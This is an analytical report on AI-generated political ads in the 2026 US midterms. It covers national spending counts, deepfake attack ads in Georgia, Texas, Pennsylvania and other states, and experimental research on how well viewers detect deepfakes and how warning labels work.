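Georgia was one of 34 states where AI-generated political ads had run by mid-October 2026. In *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks US political advertising, put national spending on such ads at $137 million through 11 October. The group had found less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

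### The national counts

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count on 28 May. Of the 33 ads it listed, 20 had first run since the beginning of April. The project published its second count on 4 September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026).

| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors | No AI disclosure |
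|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | At least $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 52% of ads |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| Through 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 73% of ads |

Independent candidates and issue groups with no clear party paid for the rest.

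Some of the growth after May probably comes from better searching. The project's staff had only just begun checking ads for AI themselves, so the September list may include older ads they had missed.

The sums are also small compared with total spending on political ads. The $19.7 million in the May count was about 1 percent of what advertisers had spent on congressional and governors' races by then. In the two weeks before 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, more than three times the AI total for the whole election cycle.

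A higher figure, $187 million, appeared after the election in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a one-paragraph item on the journalism site Nieman Lab. Deck credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero and Poynter, the institute that owns PolitiFact, but doesn't say who calculated it. It was probably the Wesleyan Media Project again, because Deck reports a more than 3,000-fold increase since 2024, and $187 million is about 3,700 times the 2024 figure of $50,000.

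Deck also writes that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That figure is more likely their share of spending, which had already reached 88 percent in October. To raise their share of the ads from 81 to 90 percent, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more ads in three weeks while everyone else released none.

### How the project finds AI ads

The project's staff follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads that carry an AI disclosure, and look for signs of AI in the ads they already track. They also use reports from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, and rely on its estimate of what each ad cost.

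These methods work best for obvious fakes. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, cited an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. But he said "we miss less obvious uses of AI". No federal rule requires advertisers to disclose those uses.

The platforms' public archives of political ads haven't been much help to researchers. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* describes how a New York University team searched Meta's and Google's archives by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created". The team couldn't filter for AI ads because the data it exported left out the labels.

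Even a complete count of spending would not measure deception. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that AI can supply a stock shot of a handshake or a convincing imitation of a candidate. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released an ad in which an AI-generated Tooth Fairy can't afford to pay children in "Kathy Hochul's New York", a reference to the Democratic governor. The character is obviously fictional, but a dollar spent on that ad adds as much to the total as a dollar spent on a deepfake.

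The count probably doesn't include the Collins video. The project covers ads on television, streaming services and digital platforms, and there is no evidence that Collins paid to promote his video on X. The project's staff could have learned of the video from the news and listed it, but an unpaid post would have added nothing to the $137 million. The spending totals therefore don't reflect the audience a deepfake reaches through reposts and news coverage.

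### Why Republicans made most of them

Republicans had larger budgets, but that explains only part of the gap. They accounted for about 58 percent of spending on Senate races in the two weeks before 11 October, well below their 88 percent share of AI ad spending.

Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. Trump and other Republican leaders have promoted AI, so Ridout thought Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads or at least not to mind them. Still, in a poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, more Republicans called AI mostly bad (27 percent) than mostly good (22 percent).

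The White House's example may have mattered more. Its digital staff set the tone for the party by posting AI-generated attacks on Trump's critics, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republicans also told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials. By April the NRSC had made more than half a dozen AI ads, including a video-game-style ad about the Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan.

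The project's method may exaggerate the party gap a little, because a deepfake of an opponent is easier to notice than a retouched crowd.

It probably affects the disclosure figures too. The share of ads without an AI disclosure rose from 52 percent in May to 73 percent in October. The May list relied heavily on news reports and on a search for disclosures that could only find labelled ads, so the staff would have found more unlabelled ads once they examined more ads themselves. Campaigns may also have become less open. The true share without a disclosure is probably above 73 percent, since the staff still miss some unlabelled ads.

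### Invented speech in Texas and Pennsylvania

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, used AI against James Talarico much as Collins had used it against Ossoff. Solender describes one of the Paxton campaign's ads, in which a fake Talarico scribbles in a Bible with a crayon and says, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian."

Talarico had once posted that "in my faith, God is nonbinary", so the script exaggerates a real statement. The crayon is an insult the campaign added, and it makes an unorthodox Christian look as if he despises the Bible. Talarico replied that Republicans were "lying about a candidate in this race" and that as a state legislator he had tried to ban political deepfakes.

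The conservative group Citizens for Sanity had already made up words for him in June. One of its ads shows him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing that "changing the gender of all your offspring" is among his favourite things. Facebook showed the ads in the series roughly 1.4 million times.

Few people would think that Talarico had really filmed the song, but they could still come away with a false idea of his policy. Tuquero found that he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad in the series shows him rolling out a mat for armed men at the border. Talarico had spoken of a "giant welcome mat", but also of "a lock on the door", which the ad left out. His campaign accused Citizens for Sanity of "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI". The group did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

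In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, released an ad in which an AI-generated Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, talks about taxes, abortion and data centres. The fake Shapiro says he fast-tracked data centres in the state right after "they handed me $5 million in political contributions".

Like the Collins script, this ad turns an opponent's accusation into a confession. But the fake Shapiro also says, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." This spoken disclosure is part of the joke, and it reaches people who never read small print. Shapiro's spokesman, Manuel Bonder, called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit". His criticism had some basis, because a viewer who knows that AI made the ad may still not know whether the story about the contributions is true.

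### Real posts with added commentary

The NRSC's best-known ad of 2026 relied mainly on Talarico's own words. On 11 March, a week after he won the Democratic primary, the committee released a digital ad of nearly 90 seconds in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out his old social media posts. In one, from before he ran for the Senate, he wrote, "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

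The Talarico ad re-voices a quotation, as the committee's Schumer ad does, but it also adds some invented speech. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the fake Talarico beaming in front of a Texas flag as he reads the post about white men. A voice whispers "white men", and he goes on, "So true. So true."

The NRSC wrote a reaction for Talarico to his own old post. The added words make him seem to endorse the post again, with relish, as a Senate candidate, though a politician might stand by an old post, regret it or want to explain it. The committee had defended its Schumer ad by pointing out that the words were Schumer's own, but it could not use that defense for "So true", which it wrote itself.

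Its spokeswoman, Samantha Cantrell, instead defended the message. She called Talarico "the most radical, woke Democrat Texas voters have ever seen" and said voters would reject his extreme statements. Talarico's campaign replied that Republicans were afraid of him and were using "stale attacks to mislead Texans". Neither addressed the use of AI. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, called such deepfakes "dangerous and wrong" in a post quoted by KION, a California television station. He wanted protection for all Americans, not only politicians.

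A small watermark accurately labeled the ad "AI GENERATED," but it did not help viewers tell Talarico's real posts from the comment he never made.

### Invented scenes in Michigan, Kentucky and New York

Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to place opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In May, the NRSC used AI to place Ossoff between Kamala Harris and Chuck Schumer.

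A Michigan ad went much further. Front Line Action, a super PAC, made a fake family photograph of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate, with the left-wing podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. In another scene, El-Sayed plays a board game with his half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi, and Piker, using cards with messages such as "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

The cards are too absurd for most viewers to take literally, but the photograph is easier to believe. The super PAC told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and people linked to his campaign. Such evidence could justify criticism of his views or allies, but not an invented family photograph, which implies a personal closeness the group would have to prove separately.

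This ad had one of the fullest disclosures of the campaign. Its makers said in both on-screen text and a voiceover that they had used AI "in whole or in part", but that wording left viewers to guess whether the photograph was fake.

The ad may also have been cheap. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a federal filing that lists $92,187.50 in spending against El-Sayed. If that sum paid for this ad, it was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the national total. The ad still drew coverage from CNN and Axios.

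In Kentucky's 6th Congressional District, No Going Back PAC ran several AI ads to help the Republican candidate, Ralph Alvarado. Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., backed the group. One ad contains several deepfakes of the Democratic candidate, Zach Dembo, including one of him just staring into the camera. Dembo told Solender that he had expected lies about his record, but "I did not expect them to lie about my appearance".

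Although a fabricated stare is minor compared with a fabricated confession, it differs from the unflattering photographs that campaigns have always used of their opponents. Those photographs show expressions the person really had, while AI lets a campaign choose any expression it wants.

Republicans also used invented scenes against each other. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes a "throuple" ad from the primary in Kentucky's 4th District, in which Representative Thomas Massie dines, holds hands and checks into a hotel with left-wing Democrats Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. Ads supporting Massie showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole. Massie lost, but the ads' effect is hard to judge because the primary cost $33 million and Trump had endorsed Gallrein.

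In New York, Blakeman's campaign made AI the premise of an attack ad on Hochul, which opens with the on-screen text "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like". It then shows her at an expensive dinner and outside a police station, where a man offers her crack. Unlike the notice on the Collins video, the opening text is hard to miss and frames what follows as an opponent's idea of Hochul. However, it also describes the ad as "truthful", even though the scenes never happened.

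### How Democrats used AI

Democratic sponsors paid for 12 percent of the 220 ads in the October count. Many of the best-known Democratic examples promote a candidate or use obvious symbols. An ad from Harry Dunn, who ran for Congress in Maryland, showed men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (the pro-Israel lobby) throwing golden basketballs at a carnival game. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey boxes Trump.

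Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Texas Senate primary to Talarico, used AI in one of her ads to make her crowd look bigger. The ad gave voters false evidence of her popularity, though it did not fabricate an opponent's words. An enlarged crowd is also harder to recognise as fake than a congressman in a boxing ring. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that even well-informed people increasingly struggle to tell which videos and images are true.

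Andrew Cuomo belongs only partly in this group, because after the Democratic primary he ran for mayor of New York City as an independent in 2025. One of his ads used AI to show him as a subway conductor, a stockbroker, a stagehand and a window washer. His campaign also used AI to attack the Democratic nominee, Zohran Mamdani, that October.

Democrats were sometimes harsher towards opponents. Scott Colom's video of a fake Cindy Hyde-Smith fleeing reporters in Mississippi, like the makeup ads, showed an invented scene without disclosing that it was fake. But no Democratic ad among these cases shows a Republican making a fabricated confession.

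### Where the Collins video stands

Collins's video came out five months before the surge that the Wesleyan Media Project noticed in April 2026, although the NRSC's Schumer ad and the AI attack on Mamdani were a few weeks older. On 18 November 2025, eight days after the Ossoff video, the Center for Democracy & Technology published a study that found campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. In June, Tuquero cited the study as describing an attitude that was already changing.

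Invented speech was still not the usual method a year later. The project doesn't publish a breakdown by type, so it's unclear how many of the 220 ads contained it. In October, Solender reviewed prominent AI ads from six races, and only those in Texas and Pennsylvania clearly showed an opponent saying things they had never said. In both states, as in Georgia, the candidate's own campaign was responsible for the ads.

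The Collins video gave viewers fewer clues that it was fake than either of those ads did. The fake Shapiro in Garrity's ad says that AI made him, and the fake Talarico in Paxton's ad defaces a Bible with a crayon. The fake Ossoff looks like a senator making a statement, and only his words are strange.

The Collins ad carried a label, unlike about three quarters of the ads in the October count. This comparison favors Collins because the project records only whether an ad has a disclosure, not whether anyone can read it on a phone.

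The video was otherwise typical. A Republican attacked a Democrat over something he had really done and tied him to an unpopular party leader. The makeup ads fit the national figures better because a Republican group paid to run them without an AI disclosure.

Voters say they object most to the kind of AI video the Collins campaign made. In a survey that the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation released in October 2026, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Greenwood reported that 84 percent disapproved even of a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

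## The election result and the evidence on whether such videos and their labels work

Ossoff won re-election on 3 November 2026 with 2,469,059 votes (59.0 percent) to Collins's 1,713,673 (41.0 percent). The Statesboro Herald's *It's official* (2026) reported that Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, certified the results on 20 November after what he called the largest statewide risk-limiting audit in Georgia history. In such an audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the reported result.

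A rout had looked unlikely a year earlier. Georgia was then one of the most high-profile Senate contests of the election cycle, according to NPR's *Jon Ossoff wins reelection in Georgia, easily defeating Republican Mike Collins* (2026). But by mid-August Ossoff led in every major public poll, according to Bluestein's *Jon Ossoff wants more than a win against Mike Collins* (2026), so he was already ahead when Senate Leadership Fund released its first makeup ad on 4 September.

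### Why the result does not measure the video's effect

Collins's large defeat does not show that the November 2025 deepfake failed or backfired. If Ossoff was going to win easily anyway, the video could have gained or lost Collins some votes and left the totals much the same. Several other influences were probably far larger.

Money was one of them. Ossoff had raised $115.9 million by 14 October, nearly 11 times as much as Collins, according to the federal filings that Semblen summarises. Outside groups did not close the gap: they reported spending $18.3 million to help Collins, mostly on attacking Ossoff, and $17.6 million to help Ossoff.

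Ossoff also had a good organisation and, it seems, the opponent he wanted. Bluestein (2026), in *Inside Jon Ossoff’s two-year strategy*, describes a Democratic operation with more than 100 field staff and 30 offices by the autumn. During the Republican primary, Ossoff's team helped damage Derek Dooley, whom they considered the stronger candidate, by releasing research on his voting record and his stance on Trump. If the deepfake helped Collins with Republican primary voters, it may also have helped Ossoff.

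Collins then faced several controversies over the summer and autumn. Reporters revealed that his son-in-law was a white nationalist influencer who had posted Nazi imagery online. A House ethics inquiry was looking into allegations, which Collins denied, that his office had paid his former chief of staff's girlfriend for work she didn't do. Less than two weeks before the election, CNN reported that Collins had joked about pushing Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, off an airplane (Dixon, 2026, *Jon Ossoff defeats Mike Collins in highly contested Senate race*).

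The national mood hurt Republicans who had none of these problems. *Behind the collapse of the Republican coalition in Georgia* (Bluestein, Lamm and Minshew, 2026) reports that the party lost every statewide contest. Its candidates drew fewer votes than in 2022 even though turnout rose. Ossoff improved on Kamala Harris's 2024 results in all 159 counties, including rural ones that Collins still won comfortably.

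The governor's race gives a rough idea of how much of Ossoff's margin came from this climate. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee, received almost 200,000 fewer votes than Ossoff but still beat Rick Jackson by nearly 9 points. So another Democrat on the same ballot won by about half of Ossoff's 18-point margin. The other half could reflect his money, his record as a senator, Collins's scandals or, to some small extent, a reaction against the deepfake. Vote totals cannot separate these effects. The video was also almost a year old by the election, so voters may have forgotten it.

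News reports about the video cited no poll or experiment that measured its effect. A proper test would have shown it to a random group of Georgians and compared their opinion of Ossoff with that of a similar group who had not seen it. Nationally, CSMaP concluded that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 election that many had predicted, but that limited data and poor disclosure made its role uncertain. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments with other videos.

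### Telling a fake from a real clip

The largest of these experiments on political deepfakes suggests that people are not very good at spotting them. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In one part of the study, respondents tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, those who knew most about politics did best but classified only about 60 percent of the clips correctly. Random guessing would get about half right.

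Whether respondents recognised a deepfake seemed to depend heavily on its content. Only 21 percent correctly identified one in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent identified one in which Trump announces his resignation shortly before the election. The clips also differed in quality and setting, which may explain part of the gap.

The Collins script contains both kinds of material. Viewers could hear "I just voted to keep the government shut down" without suspecting a fake, but "I've only seen a farm on Instagram" is more likely to make them suspicious. Patricia Murphy's friend doubted the clip for this reason. The experiment supports the earlier suspicion that a milder script would have fooled more people.

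Visible flaws may protect viewers less than experts expect. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports three studies of how distorted pictures and sound affect a video's credibility. In the third, which used realistic deepfake flaws, only the combination of deepfake visuals and deepfake narration made a video significantly less credible than the undistorted version, and the effect was small. Brian Magerko had thought the fake Ossoff's stiff head would give the video away to anyone paying attention. These results suggest that many viewers would either miss such a flaw or notice it without concluding that the video was fake.

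*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reviews two earlier findings that are also relevant to the Collins video. People find deepfakes harder to detect on a small screen such as a phone, and they are less likely to notice one when they agree with its content. Both findings apply to a Georgian who already disliked Ossoff and saw the clip while scrolling through X on a phone.

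The same research finds that people tend to overestimate their ability to tell real videos from fakes. Most of the voters CBS News interviewed in Atlanta were less confident, but the interviews are anecdotal and did not test the voters' ability.

### Video compared with text and audio

People believe false headlines too, so a deepfake can fool viewers without the video format being to blame. Barari and his colleagues tested the effect of format in the other part of their study. They showed respondents an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. For some respondents, the feed also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack ad against her or only the real stories.

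The deepfake video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, compared with 44 percent for the audio and 42 percent for the text, so the video had no measurable advantage. It made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly more than the other false versions or the attack ad did.

This evidence gives little support to critics who fear that deepfakes are uniquely powerful, since an invented quotation in plain text might have deceived as many people. Still, a deception rate of over 40 percent is alarming in any format. If a conventional attack ad does about as much damage, the Collins campaign gained little by inventing a confession. Its conventional October ad about the shutdown might have hurt Ossoff just as much without drawing the criticism.

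There are two reasons for caution about the experiment. Its deepfakes date from 2020, and newer tools can produce better ones, even though the researchers worked with industry partners and a professional actor. The experiment also gave every respondent one exposure, while outside a laboratory one format may reach many more people than another. Television stations and newspapers covered the Ossoff deepfake for days, which they would have been unlikely to do for a written attack on his shutdown vote. Their coverage brought the clip to more people but also identified it as fake.

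### Why a warning only partly works

Campaigns that label their deepfakes, and states that require these labels, assume that viewers who know a video is fake will disregard it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested that assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admits taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by swapping one actor's face for another's. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

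Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero labelled "impossible to say".

In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, compared with 0.62 for those who read the specific warning and −0.29 for the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. The warned group's average was still 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's, a difference psychologists usually call medium. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

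The third experiment used British participants and a newer kind of deepfake, generated by AI software trained on a three-minute recording of an actor. In the video, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The table shows how many participants in the second and third experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
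|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

Only 10.4 percent of the control group in the second experiment thought the official was guilty based on the video. Each figure comes from a group of 34 to 60 people, so small differences in the table mean little.

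Some people relied on the deepfake even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still concluded from it that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of the 30 people who believed the warning did the same.

This may be less irrational than it looks. A fake confession is no evidence of guilt, but the participants were judging a made-up person in a made-up story, and the confession was almost all they knew about him. Some may have answered as if they were being asked about the plot, much as a cinema audience would call a character guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of explanation.

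In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues gave participants more information. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in Britain, who all read a briefing of about 400 words on a fictional hit-and-run, including a statement from a local politician about dangerous roads. About 1,000 then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness names that politician as the driver. Half of these viewers first read a warning that the video had "been flagged as a deepfake" and was likely to be false.

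The warning lowered guilt scores considerably, accounting for about 13 percent of the variation among people who watched the video. But people who had read the warning still rated the politician as significantly more guilty than people who had seen only the briefing. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the earlier result was due to chance, though this politician was also fictional.

An older study, *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), is more encouraging about labels. It found that participants could remember with high accuracy whether a statement came from a video labelled "actual" or "deepfake", and that they were more accurate for the deepfakes. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a person can remember that a clip was fake and still think a little worse of the man in it.

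### The wording of a label

The Collins campaign's notice read "This video is AI-generated", which describes how the clip was made but does not warn that its content is false. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing these two kinds of label, with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label.

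Every label made people less likely to believe the post. In the first experiment, the plain AI label had the smallest effect, reducing belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a label describing the image as manipulated. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. That matters for Collins's video, which had no known advertising budget and relied on people sharing it. Someone who finds a fake Ossoff funny may repost it knowing that it is fake, and the next viewer may not know. The experiments used still images and asked people what they would do, so they are only a rough guide to how a video spreads.

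Labels may do even less when the message is an argument. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. This makes sense, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. A confession, however, is evidence only if the person really made it. A label should therefore weaken the Collins video more than it weakens a written argument, provided viewers take the label to mean that Ossoff never said the words.

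### What a label costs the sponsor

A disclosure may also affect what voters think of the candidate who ran the ad. Researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, and some of the ads carried an AI disclaimer. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported that voters reacted badly to the disclaimers. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the study, told Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI".

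Labels on attack ads hurt the attacker more than the target. Participants rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy and appealing than the one who made the ad, according to Brennen's remarks in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Supporters of both parties nonetheless wanted a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even for something innocuous.

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Its researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and found that a disclaimer made viewers more mistrustful of an ad even if the ad contained no AI-generated material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have to follow disclosure rules, so they have an interest in showing that the rules do harm, but their result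 agrees with the university's. Viewers' mistrust of ads that honestly disclose AI use is a real drawback of such rules.

These findings suggest one reason why campaigns print their notices so small. A large label makes the attack less believable and the attacker less likeable. With a tiny label, a campaign can largely avoid both effects and still claim to be open about its use of AI. In a survey that FiftyPlusOne describes, 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it.

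Real candidates may lose less support than fictional ones. Participants in the New York University study had no party loyalty to the people in the ads and little else to judge them by. Georgia Republicans knew Collins as a congressman and Trump ally, and many of them would have backed him against Ossoff whatever they thought of a label.

### What this implies for the Collins notice

The warnings in the deepfake experiments were much harder to miss than the notice on the Collins video. Participants read them before the clip started, along with an explanation of what a deepfake is, and Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on screen for at least five seconds. The Collins notice appeared in a corner during the clip, and on a phone, X's caption covered it. The consultants' study, the AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed but Not Understood* (2026), varied the size of its disclaimers and found that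 voters sometimes miss them entirely.

Many people who saw the video on X were therefore in much the same position as participants who got no warning. If even a prominent warning doesn't remove all of a deepfake's influence, a partly hidden one can't have protected viewers very well. Some viewers presumably realised from the account's name, the absurd lines or the news that the speech was invented.

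The experiments do not show that the video changed many opinions of Ossoff, and they probably exaggerate how much a deepfake would affect his reputation. Participants had never heard of John Carter before the clip, but Georgians had known Ossoff for years, and most had probably decided what they thought of him. Participants also had to pay attention, because Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who could not answer a simple question about the clip, whereas a person scrolling through X may watch for three seconds. The researchers asked their questions within minutes of the clip, while Georgians voted 358 days after the video.

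Better software could have the opposite effect. Clark and Lewandowsky's first deepfakes came from face-swapping tools that were already old by November 2025. With more convincing pictures and voices, viewers would be less likely to detect a fake on their own and would depend more on the label.

### The liar's dividend

Realistic deepfakes also make it easier for politicians and other public figures to dismiss real recordings as fake. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* explains that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. Jay Bookman had this in mind when he joked about whether to believe Marjorie Taylor Greene's real apology.

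There is some evidence that the tactic works. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise several of their own studies in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. They found that politicians could gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal was fake, and the effect was not limited to one party. At the time of the studies, though, denials were less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report.

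Party loyalty makes people more willing to doubt real footage. In the detection test by Barari and his colleagues, one genuine clip showed Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a post-election deal. Half of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats believed it was authentic. A genuine clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 convinced 81 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. The researchers had asked respondents to look for fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at home, but that would not explain why the two parties disagreed so much about the same clips.

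Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments gave similar but less consistent results. When they falsely warned people that the real recording of the bribe confession was a deepfake, the share who thought the official guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the same false warning did not significantly change whether people thought the real video was fake. Participants also had no obvious reason to think the warning was self-serving, whereas voters may take into account that a politician who calls a damaging recording a deepfake has a clear motive to lie.

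If a genuine recording of Ossoff insulting farmers ever came out, the Collins video would make a claim that it was fake more plausible. His supporters could point out that an opponent had already faked one.
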